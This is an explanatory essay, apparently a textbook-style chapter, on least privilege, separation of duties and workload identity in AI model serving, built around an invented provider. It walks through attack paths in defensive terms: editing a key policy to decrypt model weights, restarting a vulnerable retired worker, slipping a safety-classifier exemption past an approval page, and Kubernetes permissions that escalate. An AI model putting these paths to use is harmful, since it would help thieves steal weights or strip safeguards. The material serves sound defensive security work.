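# Least privilege and separation of administrative duties in AI model serving

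## What does an AI serving system consist of, and who holds power over it?

Least privilege and separation of duties are two long-standing rules of computer security. Least privilege means that each person and program holds only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. Separation of duties means that no single person or account can complete a sensitive action alone or hide having done it. Companies that offer AI models over the internet have particular reason to care about both. An attacker who takes over one of their accounts can do anything that account is permitted to do, and can use any passwords and keys it has access to to get into other systems. Security writers call this the account's blast radius, or more plainly its reach.

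The model behind a chat assistant consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its provider. A serving system is the set of machines and programs that load the weights, receive requests and return answers. Both the programs and the people who administer the system hold permissions over it.

### One request

Halyard, an invented company, serves a single model to paying customers. A customer's question first reaches the gateway, the only part of the system that faces the internet. The gateway checks the customer's credential, counts the request against a limit and looks up the customer's settings. *Baseline Security Controls*, from the research organization RAND, recommends gateways for this purpose. It also recommends giving each application its own access token, with only the privileges that application needs.

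The gateway sends the question to a safety classifier, a smaller program that scores text for content Halyard forbids, such as instructions for making a weapon. If the score is high, the system refuses the question. Otherwise, the question goes to an inference worker, the program that runs the model. The worker runs on a machine with AI accelerators, chips suited to the large matrix multiplications that make up a model's calculation, and keeps the weights in memory for as long as it runs. It turns the question into numbers, multiplies them by the weights and builds up an answer. The classifier also scores the answer before the gateway sends it to the customer. Each component writes to the log store, which records the customer who asked, the classifier's decisions and the worker that answered.

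### Behind the request

Customers do not interact with the other half of the system. The control plane starts, configures and stops the programs that answer requests. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a cloud service's control plane as a set of administration interfaces through which an operator can shut down, duplicate or reconfigure services, including their security settings. Halyard also has a weight store, which keeps the weights as an encrypted file, and a key service, which holds the means to decrypt that file and a policy listing who may request it. Finally, a policy store contains the serving policy, which is the group of settings that determine how the model behaves and for whom. These settings are the standing instructions that precede every conversation, the classifier's thresholds,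 the customers exempt from them, and the routing of requests.

All four come into play whenever a worker starts. Suppose traffic rises and Halyard needs one more.

1. The control plane picks a free machine and starts the worker program on it.
2. The worker copies the encrypted weights from the weight store. It can do nothing with them yet.
3. The worker sends the key service signed evidence of which software it is running (attestation).
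4. The key service compares the evidence with its policy. On a match it returns the decryption key, locked so that only this worker can open it.
5. The worker decrypts the weights into memory, reads the current serving policy and begins to take requests.

The design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic outline commonly uses two layers of keys. A data key encrypts the weights, and a second key, which stays inside the key service, encrypts the data key. A thief who copies the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key stored with them still cannot decrypt either.

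### Five roles and six powers

Halyard divides its administration among five roles. The platform operator runs the control plane. The weight custodian looks after the weight store and the key service's policy, the policy owner decides what the policy store contains, and the log custodian keeps the logs. When something goes wrong, the incident lead takes charge and may halt the service. Together, these people hold six powers that an attacker would want.

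| Power | Who holds it at Halyard to begin with | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Read the weights | Weight custodian, through the key policy | A copy of the model that runs anywhere, with no classifier, no logs and no off switch |
| Change serving policy | Policy owner | Forbidden answers for one chosen account, or altered answers for every customer |
| Read or delete logs | Log custodian | Customers' private questions, and a way to erase the traces of other actions |
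| Stop the service | Incident lead and platform operator | An outage at a moment of the attacker's choosing |
| Restart the service | Platform operator | A say in which version comes back up, and the means to undo an emergency stop |
| Grant access to others | Platform operator | Any of the other five powers, and a spare account for later |

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sorts security violations into unauthorized release of information, unauthorized modification and unauthorized denial of use. Four of Halyard's powers fit these categories easily. Restarting and granting access fit less well, because they are useful to an attacker mainly as a way to gain the other powers.

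When a key service controls decryption of the weights, anyone the key policy authorizes can decrypt them without knowing the key. Anyone allowed to edit that policy can therefore decrypt the weights too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over a company's cloud administrator account. He finds the encrypted weights in storage, identifies the key that protects them, adds himself to the key policy with one edit and asks the key service to decrypt them, all without breaking any cryptography. The consequences go beyond the loss of a trade secret. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists replication of the model, degraded performance and targeted attacks among the results of theft or tampering.

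The power to restart programs deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because the person who performs a restart may also choose what to start. Suppose Halyard retires a worker program because of a security flaw but forgets to remove it from the key policy. An attacker with control-plane access can restart the old program, and the key service will still release the key to it. The attacker can then exploit the flaw to run their own code next to the decrypted weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this attack for workers inside hardware-protected memory and call it devastating.

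Saltzer and Schroeder showed why a list of current permissions understates what an account can do. To learn whether a person could get at a file, one has to ask whether he has access now, whether he can change the rule that governs access, whether he can change who may change that rule, and so on. Halyard's platform operator, for example, cannot read the weights or edit the key policy. But Halyard's staff accounts run on the control plane, so the operator can make himself a weight custodian and then do both. To find everything an account can do, one starts from the permissions it holds, adds every permission that those allow it to obtain, and repeats until nothing new turns up.

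### The two rules and their official wording

Least privilege, one of eight design principles Saltzer and Schroeder listed, requires that every program and user work with only the privileges needed for the job. They were concerned with accidents and errors at least as much as with attackers. They argued that narrow privileges limit the damage from a mistake and reduce the ways privileged programs can interfere with one another. If someone does misuse a privilege, there are also fewer programs to examine.

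*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), published by the American standards institute NIST, is the catalogue of protections that US government systems draw on. It sets out least privilege in control AC-6 and separation of duties in AC-5, and a minor revision in August 2025 changed neither. Under AC-6, an organization should give people, and the programs that act for them, no more access than their assigned work requires. Including programs matters in a serving system because they do nearly all the work. NIST adds that an organization may have to create extra accounts and roles to make privileges narrow enough. The sentence in AC-6 contains no time limit, but one follows from it, since access stops being necessary when the task is over. An optional addition to the control calls for periodic review of who still needs which privileges, which is much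 slower than having permissions expire automatically.

Separation of duties came into computing from bookkeeping. Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, observed that most discussion of computer security concerned the disclosure of secrets, whereas businesses worry first about the integrity of their records. One of their main defenses against fraud and error was separation of duties, which divides an operation into parts that different people carry out. A clerk who orders goods and approves the payment can invent a supplier, but needs an accomplice if someone else has to record the delivery.

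Separation of duties is control AC-5 in the NIST catalogue. An organization must identify and document the duties that need separating, and must then "define system access authorizations to support separation of duties". NIST leaves the choice of duties to the organization, but the accompanying discussion names one pair: the people who administer access control should not also administer audit functions. Halyard formally follows that advice by having a platform operator and a separate log custodian. However, the platform operator can grant himself the log custodian's permissions, so the separation depends on his choosing not to.

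AI developers have adopted both rules in their own terms. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of these companies, defines separation of duties as dividing tasks so that no individual or team can carry out operations with a broad impact on the whole system. It separately lists a requirement that two or more administrators cooperate on a security-critical task. This is close to two-party authorization, a technical requirement that a second authorized person approve an action before it can happen. A company can divide duties without requiring approval for single actions, and vice versa.

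### Static and dynamic separation

Most organizations grant permissions through roles, and a person assigned to a role gets its permissions. Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues drafted the standard model for this in *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (2001). Roles are convenient, but NIST warns that a role raises the risk when it gives its holders access to more information than they need.

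Static separation forbids anyone to hold two conflicting roles, while dynamic separation lets a person hold both but not use both on the same task. In software that passes work from person to person, administrators enforce static separation when they assign roles, and the software enforces dynamic separation while the work is under way (Botha and Eloff, 2001).

Halyard uses both. Nobody there may be both platform operator and log custodian, because that person could act and then erase the record, and the combination would never be harmless. However, Halyard is small, so one engineer is both policy owner and incident lead. She may halt the service on Tuesday and adjust a classifier threshold the following week, but she may not declare an incident and then, as policy owner, write the exemption that the incident supposedly requires.

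Both static and dynamic rules have gaps. A static rule checks only the roles a person holds now, so an engineer can begin a change in one role, move to another job and finish the change there without ever holding both roles at once. Halyard can close this gap by settling all unfinished work before it removes a role, or by keeping a history. The dynamic rule in the role-based standard only stops a person from having two roles active at the same time, so someone can pass the check by logging out and logging back in under the other role.

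Nash and Poland had already described a stricter policy from commercial practice, one that the US Defense Department's security criteria of the time could not enforce by themselves. Such policies apply the restriction to each object individually, so a clerk may enter one payment and approve another but may never do both to the same payment. To enforce this, the system must record who did what to each object. Halyard's policy store therefore has to record the author of every change in a place the author cannot edit.

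### Why one rule cannot stand in for the other

Suppose Halyard's policy owner has only one permission, to edit the list of customers whose requests skip the safety classifier. A few customers do legitimate security research and need the exemption. An attacker steals her session, adds his own customer account to the list and starts asking for attack code. Least privilege does not prevent this attack, because she needs that permission to do her job.

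So Halyard separates the duties by adding an approval page, where a colleague has to confirm every new exemption. But to get the page working, Halyard gave both people administrator rights to the database underneath the policy store and never revoked them. The attacker takes over either account and writes the exemption directly into the database, so the approval page receives no request and the second person doesn't find out about the exemption. Adding a third approver with the same rights would make this worse by giving the attacker another account to try.

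The approval is effective only once Halyard removes the database rights from both of them, so that an exemption can reach the store only through the page.

### How this differs from an ordinary web service

Nearly everything above also applies to a web shop, which has a gateway, keys, logs and administrators. The weights set an AI service apart. Each request to a shop touches only a few of the many records in its database, so the shop can limit a web server's account to small queries and expect a thief who captures it to get only part of the data. After a breach, the shop can also reset the passwords and issue new keys. An inference worker, by contrast, must have the model loaded before it can answer any request. The weights are a single asset, a copy is as good as the original, and the provider can't revoke a stolen copy.

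The weights must be decrypted in memory while the model runs, which limits how much encryption can protect them. The calculation needs full access to the weights, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge that methods for calculating on encrypted numbers are not mature enough for the scale and speed that serving requires. The largest models have from hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, which may be spread across many accelerators. When a model spans several machines, each machine holds only part of the weights, but the group holds a complete copy. The control plane creates another complete copy each time it starts another group to meet demand. The size of the weights would slow a thief somewhat, but a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection running at full speed could transfer in under half an hour.

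Special hardware can keep the operating system, and therefore most administrators, out of the memory that holds the decrypted weights. The program inside the protected memory must still be able to read the weights. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND strongly recommends such hardware, where it is available, for models at the top two of its five security levels for weights.

Least privilege can therefore restrict the worker only so far. Halyard can block the worker's access to the open internet, stop it from editing the key policy and prevent staff from logging in to it, but it must give the worker the weights. The security of the weights depends heavily on step four of the start-up sequence, where the key service has to tell a genuine worker from an attacker's program each time the control plane starts a worker.

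## How do services prove who they are without permanent passwords?

Many programs at Halyard, including the key service, must check the identity of the programs that contact them. For example, the gateway calls the classifier, workers write to the log store, and the control plane sends commands to all of them. A service identity is an account that belongs to a program rather than a person. Traditionally, a program proves its service identity with its own password, usually a static API key.

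### The static key

A static API key is a long random string that a program sends with every request. The receiving service looks the string up and treats whoever sent it as the owner. Copies of the key tend to end up in many places. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, a guide for customers who want to stop using static keys, tells them to remove the old key from their automated build systems, the settings of their containers (packaged programs) and engineers' command-line profiles. A thief needs only one copy, which works until somebody revokes the key. Revoking it also immediately breaks every program that still relies on it.

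Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running programs across many machines, once gave its programs credentials, called tokens, with similar faults, described in *KEP-1205* (2019), the design document for their replacement. The old tokens had no intended recipient, so a service that received one could use it to impersonate the sender anywhere else. Any component that could read a program's stored token could do anything the program could. A stolen token also stayed valid for as long as the program's account existed, unless administrators replaced the key used to sign it, which few did.

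### How a platform vouches for a program

The platform that launches a program has a record of the machine and service identity it used. The replacement for static keys relies on that record.

1. The platform starts the program under a service identity.
2. An issuer, which may be part of the platform, checks the record and confirms which program is asking.
3. The issuer signs a token, a short text containing the program's name (the subject), the one service that should accept it (the audience) and an expiry time.
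4. The program sends the token to that service, which checks the signature, the audience and the time.

The issuer signs each token with a private key and publishes a matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. The recipient therefore has no secret to store, and no engineer has to create or copy a password. Most of these tokens use a format called JSON Web Token, in which each field is called a claim.

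### Kubernetes tokens

Kubernetes runs programs in pods, small groups of containers that share a machine. An agent on each machine, the kubelet, requests a token for each pod and writes it to a file inside the pod. According to Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts*, this token lasts one hour by default, and its audience is the cluster's control interface, the API server. A pod can have further tokens for other audiences. If Halyard's worker sends the log store a token whose audience is the log store, a thief who steals it from there cannot use it at the key service, provided the key service checks the audience. Kubernetes leaves that check to the recipient.

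The token also contains the pod's name and unique identifier. The API server stops accepting the token within a minute of the pod's deletion. Kubernetes has no other specific way to cancel such a token early. Services outside the cluster often check the token's signature without consulting the API server, so they accept the token until it expires. To find out whether the pod still exists, they must send the token to the cluster for review.

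Kubernetes can extend the lifetime of the token it automatically supplies from about an hour to as much as a year, which undoes much of the benefit of short-lived tokens. The extension keeps older programs working, because they read their token only once, at start-up, and would otherwise fail after an hour. Kubernetes still reports a lifetime of about an hour to the software that renews the token. Gardener, a tool for managing clusters, documents the extension as on by default. The API server rejects the token once the pod is deleted, but an inference worker may run for weeks, and a thief could use its original token all that time. Kubernetes records each use of a token past its reported lifetime in its audit log, so Halyard can find the programs that depend on the extension, fix them and then switch the extension off.

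### SPIFFE and SPIRE

Halyard may also have machines outside Kubernetes. SPIFFE is an open standard for identifying programs on any platform, and SPIRE is its reference implementation. A SPIRE server holds the signing keys, and an agent runs on every machine. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes two rounds of checking, one for the machine and one for the program.

When a new machine starts, its agent has to prove which machine it is on. On Amazon's cloud, for example, the agent fetches the machine's identity document and sends it to the server, which confirms it with Amazon. The server then gives the agent an identity and the registration entries for that machine. Each entry pairs a name, such as "inference worker", with the properties a program must have to receive it. These might be a Unix user ID or a Kubernetes service account.

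The worker then requests its identity from the agent over a local connection, without presenting a password. The agent uses the operating system to identify the calling process, looks up the process's properties and compares them with the entries. If they match, the agent returns the identity as a token or certificate. With older secret stores, a program needed a first password to fetch its other passwords, and this method removes that need. Where no platform can identify the machine, an administrator can supply a join token, which expires once the agent uses it.

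The properties in a registration entry describe only how the platform started a process. If an attacker takes over Halyard's worker through a flaw in its code, the worker keeps its user number and service account, so the agent continues to issue the worker's identity.

### Exchanging a token with another company

A token from Halyard's cluster works at another company only if that company has agreed to trust the token's issuer. This arrangement is called workload identity federation, and it usually relies on OpenID Connect, a standard for signed identity tokens. The outside company checks Halyard's token and returns one of its own. Cloud providers have long offered this exchange, and companies that sell access to AI models are starting to offer it too. Anthropic made its version generally available in June 2026, as it announced in *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity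 Federation* (2026). OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* describes a similar service.

Suppose Halyard has a program, the grader, that uses Claude to mark answers that Halyard's own model gives to test questions. An administrator registers Halyard's SPIRE server with Anthropic as an issuer, then creates a service account for the grader, then writes a federation rule that connects the issuer to the service account. Anthropic's *WIF reference* sets out what a rule may contain.

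| Part of the rule | What it does | Halyard's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Matches the program's name exactly, or by its beginning if the value ends in an asterisk | The grader's exact name |
| Audience | Requires a token made out to a given recipient | Anthropic's API |
| Claims | Requires exact values in other fields of the token | None |
| Condition | Applies a logical expression to the fields | None |
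| Target | Names the service account the program will act as | The grader's account |
| Workspace | Sets whose quota, billing and rate limits apply | The testing team's workspace |
| Scope | Limits which parts of the API the new token can use | Inference only |
| Token lifetime | 60 to 86,400 seconds, with a default of 3,600 | 600 seconds |

Anthropic rejects a rule that checks only the audience, since it would let in every program that can get a token from that issuer. An overly broad wildcard in the subject can have nearly the same effect. If the subject matches every program whose name begins with "inference", anyone who can register a program with such a name can also use Claude at Halyard's expense.

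At run time, the grader gets an identity token from SPIRE that lasts five minutes by default, and sends it to Anthropic with the rule's identifier. Anthropic checks the signature and expiry time, and by default refuses any token issued for longer than an hour. If the token has a serial number, Anthropic accepts it only once. The caller gets the same generic error for every failed check, so that an attacker cannot work out the rule by trial and error. Halyard's administrators can see why a check failed in the authentication history.

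If everything matches, Anthropic returns an access token, which lasts for the shorter of the rule's lifetime and twice the time left on the identity token, but never less than a minute. For example, if the grader's identity token has four minutes left and the rule allows ten, the access token lasts eight. But an access token for OpenAI's API lasts at most an hour and never outlives the identity token behind it, according to OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange*.

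Customers can easily lose part of the benefit. Anthropic's default scope grants the same access as an ordinary API key for the workspace, so a customer who keeps that scope gets a short-lived credential with as much access as before. If the old key is still in the program's settings, Anthropic's software uses it and ignores federation. In the *Tutorial* from Defakto, a company that sells SPIFFE identities, customers raise the maximum lifetime of identity tokens to 24 hours to match Defakto's default, and leave the single-use check until they move to production.

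The same exchange can also give a service access to a cloud provider's storage. If Halyard rents its weight store, a worker can trade its cluster token at startup for a cloud token that only permits reading the encrypted weights. Anthropic similarly gives Claude agents identity tokens that last ten minutes, and customers can let the agents trade these for access to Amazon's or Google's cloud.

### What a short lifetime buys

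If a program uses each credential until it expires and a thief copies the current one at a random moment, the stolen credential will work for half its lifetime on average. This is because the theft is equally likely to happen at any point in that lifetime. A stolen one-hour token therefore works for an average of 30 minutes, while a key that Halyard replaces every 90 days works for an average of 45 days, which is 2,160 times as long.

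Programs usually renew tokens early, which slightly increases the average time a stolen token has left. The kubelet starts replacing a one-hour token at 48 minutes, when 80 percent of its life has passed. A token copied from the pod's file at a random time is therefore at most 48 minutes old, and on average it is 24 minutes old with 36 minutes left. A thief who can watch the file can wait for a new token and get the full hour.

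Short lifetimes help most when a leaked credential is found long after it was issued. Keys turn up in old backups, log files and code published by mistake, but a one-hour token found in last week's backup is useless. Short lifetimes help less against a thief who is ready to act at once. The two-terabyte model described earlier takes about 27 minutes to transfer. If a one-hour token gave access to a readable copy, a thief who took the token at a random moment would have enough time to transfer the model in about 56 percent of cases. Halyard would want tokens for that kind of permission to last only a few minutes, but a service that checks the token only at the start of a download may still let the download finish.

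Providers differ in how quickly a customer can cut off a stolen token. Anthropic's *Archive Federation Rule* explains that archiving a rule stops new exchanges immediately, but tokens already issued stay valid until they expire, which could take a day at the longest setting. OpenAI's *Codex federation rule reference*, which covers access to OpenAI's coding tool, explains that disabling a rule also revokes the tokens issued through it, but editing the rule's checks does not. Google Cloud's *Token types* lists the ordinary access token for a service account, which can last up to 12 hours, as impossible to revoke. A company that cannot revoke its tokens should set their lifetime according to how much damage a thief could do before they expire.

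### When the thief controls the machine

These calculations assume that the thief takes one token and leaves. But the grader's software needs a fresh identity token every few minutes, and an attacker who controls the machine where it runs can read each one as it arrives or ask the agent for another. Cutting the token lifetime from an hour to five minutes doesn't stop him from getting new ones. His access lasts until Halyard removes him from the machine or blocks the identity, plus whatever time remains on his last token.

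An attacker with full control of a machine can act as any program there, because the kubelet may request tokens for every pod on the machine and the SPIRE agent keeps the identities of all the machine's programs ready for use. Kubernetes and SPIRE both limit this power to the programs on that one machine, so choosing where programs run is a security decision. If Halyard ran a worker and the program that edits the key policy on the same machine, their separate service identities would offer little protection against someone who had taken over the machine.

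The single-use check can expose an intruder who exchanges the grader's identity token before the grader does. The grader's own attempt then fails, and the authentication history records a reused token. However, faulty retry loops produce the same record, and Anthropic names them as the usual cause. An intruder can also avoid triggering the check by requesting a new token instead of using the grader's.

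### Tokens tied to a key

The tokens described so far are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. Both Anthropic and OpenAI return bearer tokens from their exchanges. The alternative is to tie a token to a private key that stays with the client, so a copy of the token is useless without the key.

Mutual TLS is one way to tie a token to the client it was issued to. In an ordinary encrypted web connection, only the server proves its identity with a certificate. In mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate and proves during the opening exchange that it holds the matching private key. The issuer can put a fingerprint of the client's certificate into the token, and the recipient then refuses the token over any connection made with a different certificate.

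The other common method, DPoP (demonstrating proof of possession), does not need client certificates. With each request, the client signs a statement containing the address it is calling, the type of request, the time and a serial number. The token contains a fingerprint of the client's public key, and the recipient checks the signature against that fingerprint. A thief who captures both the token and the signed statement cannot reuse them for a different request, and a recipient that remembers serial numbers also refuses an exact repeat.

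A system can require a certificate alongside a token without tying the token to that certificate. OpenAI lets customers obtain a token by presenting a certificate, and requires an accepted certificate again on each API request. But it checks the two independently, and according to its documentation, the token is not tied to a certificate or a DPoP key. A thief with the grader's token and another certificate that OpenAI accepts from Halyard could therefore use them together, if the token's other restrictions allowed it. By contrast, Google Cloud lists its tokens for AI agents as bound to a client certificate. The Kubernetes designers hoped in 2019 to bind tokens to keys eventually, but the binding Kubernetes now documents is to objects in the cluster, such as pods.

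Key-bound tokens protect well against leaks through logs, proxies and dishonest recipients. They protect less well against an intruder on the client's machine, who can use the private key there. If the key is stored in a security chip that prevents it from being copied, the intruder can still use the chip to sign, but cannot continue from another computer after Halyard removes them from the machine.

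### The issuer's signing key

Every recipient relies on the issuer's signature. Someone who steals the issuer's private key can write a token for any program, with any audience and expiry time, without touching the machine where the program runs. Checking for reused serial numbers won't catch the forged token, because its serial number will be new. Binding tokens to client keys doesn't help either, because the forger can put the fingerprint of his own key into the token. Anthropic warns customers that federation is "only as strong as the upstream identity provider that signs the JWT".

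Halyard can limit the damage from a stolen signing key by having several issuers. Anthropic suggests a separate issuer for each environment, so that a thief who takes the key of a loosely guarded test cluster cannot use it to sign tokens for production programs. Halyard can also keep the key off the machines that run the cluster. Kubernetes traditionally reads its signing key from a file on the control plane, but it has had stable support for a separate signing service since version 1.36. After a theft, the issuer has to withdraw the matching public key, but recipients may accept tokens signed with the stolen key until they refresh their copies of the public keys. OpenAI, for example, keeps its copy for ten minutes.

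An attacker can also change the list of issuers that a recipient trusts instead of targeting the key. Registering an issuer with Anthropic requires an administrator role in the customer's organization, and anyone with that role can add their own issuer and write a rule for it. Programs that use administrative tokens can create rules for ordinary API access, but Anthropic doesn't let them create rules that issue more administrative tokens.

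In May and June 2023, a hacking group used a stolen Microsoft signing key, created in 2016, to forge login tokens and break into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558 and links it to China. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated major incidents, concluded in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion.

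The break-in depended on two failures. First, Microsoft should have retired the key in 2021, but it stopped replacing its consumer signing keys that year after a manual replacement led to a large outage, and no alarm warned staff about the old key. Second, the key was for consumer accounts and should never have opened a government mailbox. The software that checked tokens for Microsoft's business email verified the signature but didn't check whether the key was allowed to sign for business accounts. It is still unknown how the group obtained the key. Microsoft suggested in September 2023 that the key had leaked in a crash record, but conceded in March 2024 that it had found no such record containing it.

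Microsoft has since changed how it stores its keys and checks tokens. Its September 2024 progress report on the Secure Future Initiative, the security program it began after the theft, said that it now generated, stored and automatically replaced the signing keys for consumer and business accounts in hardware security modules, which are devices built to sign without releasing the key. In April 2025, Microsoft reported that it had moved the consumer signing service to virtual machines with hardware-protected memory and was moving the business service too. By then, according to the company, a single hardened library checked 90 percent of the tokens that its business identity service issued for Microsoft's own applications. The remaining 10 percent matter because the 2023 attack depended on one product with a faulty check. With the hardware modules, an intruder who controls the signing service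 can still request false signatures while he has access, but he should no longer be able to take the key and use it years later.

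## What should each service and administrator be allowed to do?

A valid token identifies the caller to a Halyard service, which must then decide what that caller may do. Halyard records these decisions in a table with a row for each program and staff role and a column for each of the six powers.

It first moves the power to grant access from the platform operator to a new role, the access administrator, who has no other power, and gives separate service identities to two programs in the control plane. The deployer starts and stops workers, and the policy updater copies approved settings into the policy store.

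| Identity or role | Ordinary tasks | Read weights | Change serving policy | Read or delete logs | Stop | Restart | Grant access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Check credentials, pass on questions | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Safety classifier | Score questions and answers | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Inference worker | Answer questions | One version, in memory | – | – | – | – | – |
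| Key service | Check evidence, release keys | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Deployer | Start and stop workers | – | – | – | Yes | Approved versions | – |
| Policy updater | Copy settings to the policy store | – | Approved changes | – | – | – | – |
| Platform operator | Maintain machines and clusters | – | – | – | Yes | Approved versions | – |
| Weight custodian | Add and retire model versions | With approval | – | – | – | – | – |
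| Policy owner | Propose thresholds and exemptions | – | With approval | – | – | – | – |
| Log custodian | Search logs for auditors | – | – | Read | – | – | – |
| Incident lead | Direct the response to an incident | – | – | Read, during an incident | Yes | – | – |
| Access administrator | Assign staff to roles | – | – | – | – | – | With approval |

A dash means that Halyard grants nothing. Every program may also add entries to the log store, but none may read them back.

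### Why some of the cells are empty

The gateway is allowed to send questions to the model but not to read its weights. The worker runs the model and returns only the text of the answer. Halyard can count a customer's questions, slow them down or cut the customer off, but it has no such control over someone who has copied the weights. An attacker with query access can still collect answers in bulk and train an imitation on them. However, the imitation is a different and usually weaker model, and collecting the answers creates traffic that Halyard can see.

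Each worker needs to read only the weights of the version it serves. Halyard keeps unreleased versions in the same store, so if every worker could read the whole store, a flaw in the oldest worker would expose the newest model. The key service can unlock the weights of every version, so Halyard blocks it from downloading any of the encrypted files.

The gateway and the classifier process each question as it arrives, but they should not be able to read the logs. An intruder in the gateway can see the questions passing through it until Halyard removes him. With access to the log store, he would also get the past year's questions.

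People at Halyard argue most about the platform operator's permissions. When a worker crashes, the quickest way to find the fault is often to log in to the machine and save a copy of the program's memory, which includes the model's weights. Halyard instead gives the operator error counts, temperatures and memory use, and accepts that some faults will take longer to find.

The access administrator may not assign a role to herself. A colleague must also confirm each assignment she makes, because she could otherwise give the role to a friend or to a fake account she had created. The weight custodian's access also requires approval, a subject that needs separate treatment.

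### Roles, and denial by default

Halyard enforces most of the table through role-based access control. In Kubernetes, a role lists the actions it allows on each type of object, such as reading secrets (stored passwords and keys) or creating pods. A binding attaches the role to a user, a group or a service account. The API server refuses any request that no binding allows, which security engineers call default denial.

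Kubernetes RBAC rules can only add access, according to the unofficial *Kubernetes RBAC Configuration Reference*. An administrator therefore can't grant access to everything in a cluster and then exclude the secrets. An account with two roles gets the permissions of both, so deleting a permission from one role has no effect if the other still grants it. To take a permission away, Halyard has to find every binding that supplies it.

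Kubernetes' official guide, *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*, recommends bindings that apply to one namespace (a named section of a cluster) over bindings that apply to the whole cluster. It also warns against wildcards, because a role that allows every action on every type of object also covers types that don't exist yet. If Halyard installs an extension next year that stores customers' keys as a new type of object, a wildcard from this year will automatically cover those keys. Google Cloud's *Best practices for GKE RBAC* adds that administrators should avoid a cluster's default roles and groups.

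Companies often take staff roles from their employee login system. Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets, controls access to its stored secrets by mapping groups in the login service Okta to permissions. New staff get the right access as soon as someone puts them in the right group. Anyone who can edit the groups can also give people access to the secrets, and so belongs in the table with the other people who grant access.

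### Attributes, for version, cluster, purpose and time

Roles become hard to manage when access depends on several conditions. Suppose Halyard serves four versions of its model from three clusters, and separates the workers that serve customers from those that run internal tests. It would need 24 roles, one for each combination, and six more for each new version.

Attribute-based access control decides each request by comparing properties of the caller, the object and the circumstances. One rule in the key service can then replace all 24 roles. The service releases a decryption key only if:

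- the deployer assigned the worker the same model version that the key unlocks;
- the worker runs in the cluster that the key belongs to;
- Halyard has approved that version for the worker's purpose, serving or testing;
- the request comes within ten minutes of the deployer's order to start the worker.

The version condition keeps a worker for the oldest model from getting a key for the newest one. The cluster condition prevents an identity stolen in one cluster from being used to get keys in another. The purpose condition matters because internal testers sometimes run a model with the safety classifier off, and Halyard does not want customers' requests to reach those workers. The time condition stops someone who steals a worker's identity in the afternoon from requesting a key that the worker needed only in the morning. It doesn't stop someone who controls the deployer, because they can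 order a new start and get another ten minutes.

The rule is secure only if an attacker can't choose the facts it relies on. If a worker states its own purpose in the request, an attacker will state whichever purpose gets the key. The issuer therefore has to put these properties in the signed token, and Halyard has to restrict who may change the records that the issuer consults. Kubernetes has a well-known case of this problem, because some security and network rules apply according to the labels that administrators attach to a namespace. According to Kubernetes, a user who is allowed to edit those labels may be able to move the namespace under a more permissive rule, or open a route to a service that administrators meant to keep closed.

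Kubernetes' ordinary role bindings have no expiry date. To give an engineer access for two hours, Halyard needs another program to delete the binding afterwards. That program needs the right to edit bindings, so it goes into the table too.

### Permissions that grant more than they appear to

The table describes what Halyard intends to allow, but the permissions in the cluster can allow much more, because some permissions include others without listing them.

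The most important case is the right to create workloads, which a deployer needs to start workers. A pod can run under any service account in its namespace, so anyone allowed to create pods there can do whatever those accounts can do. They can also read the namespace's secrets by attaching them to a pod. If the cluster accepts privileged pods, which have broad rights over the machine they run on, they can take over the machine. Kubernetes advises administrators to treat boundaries within a namespace as weak, to put programs that need different levels of trust in separate namespaces, and to reject privileged pods from anyone they don't fully trust.

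Kubernetes normally prevents users from creating a role with more rights than they have, or from binding themselves to one. The `escalate` permission removes the first restriction, and `bind` removes the second. The `impersonate` permission lets one user act as another. Kubernetes recommends impersonation for administrators, who can work from an account with few rights and borrow stronger ones when needed. This prevents accidents, such as deleting the wrong object, but gives little protection if the account is stolen, because the thief can borrow the same rights.

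The guidance covers several more, some of which sound harmless.

| Permission | Apparent use | What else it allows |
|---|---|---|
| List secrets | See which secrets exist | Reading their contents, which come with the list |
| Request service-account tokens | Supply a program with a token | Acting as that program |
| Read a machine's proxy interface | Inspect the machine | Running commands in every pod on it, outside the audit log |
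| Create persistent volumes | Provide disk space | Reading the machine's own files, including other programs' data |
| Create and approve certificate requests | Issue login certificates | Logging in under any name, including a system component's |
| Control admission webhooks | Check new objects | Reading every object that enters the cluster, and sometimes altering it |
| Create objects without a quota | Store settings | Overloading the cluster's database and causing an outage |

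An auditor can't rely on the names of permissions. On the machine's proxy interface, the `get` permission allows its holder to run commands, although elsewhere `get` means reading. An auditor who approves everything labelled `get` will therefore have approved running commands. The last row describes a way to gain one of Halyard's six powers, because a program with no right to stop anything can still bring the service down. Halyard can prevent that by limiting how many objects each account may create.

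### Calculating reach

Halyard can now check whether its cluster matches its table by drawing a directed graph. Each identity, role and power is a point, and an arrow from one point to another means that whoever controls the first can obtain the second. An account's reach is everything that can be obtained by following arrows from it.

The inference worker is a sensible place to start because it handles text from strangers and, on some platforms, also runs models from strangers. The security company Wiz found that a malicious model on Hugging Face's shared inference machines could have gained higher privileges and reached other customers' model data.

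Halyard's survey of its own cluster produces these arrows:

1. The inference worker can read the weights.
2. The worker can list the secrets in its namespace, because an engineer once wanted it to read a single setting there. One of the secrets is a long-lived token for the deployer, left over from an old script.
3. The deployer can stop and restart the service.
4. The deployer can create workloads in the workers' namespace. The policy updater's account is in the same namespace, so the deployer can act as the policy updater.
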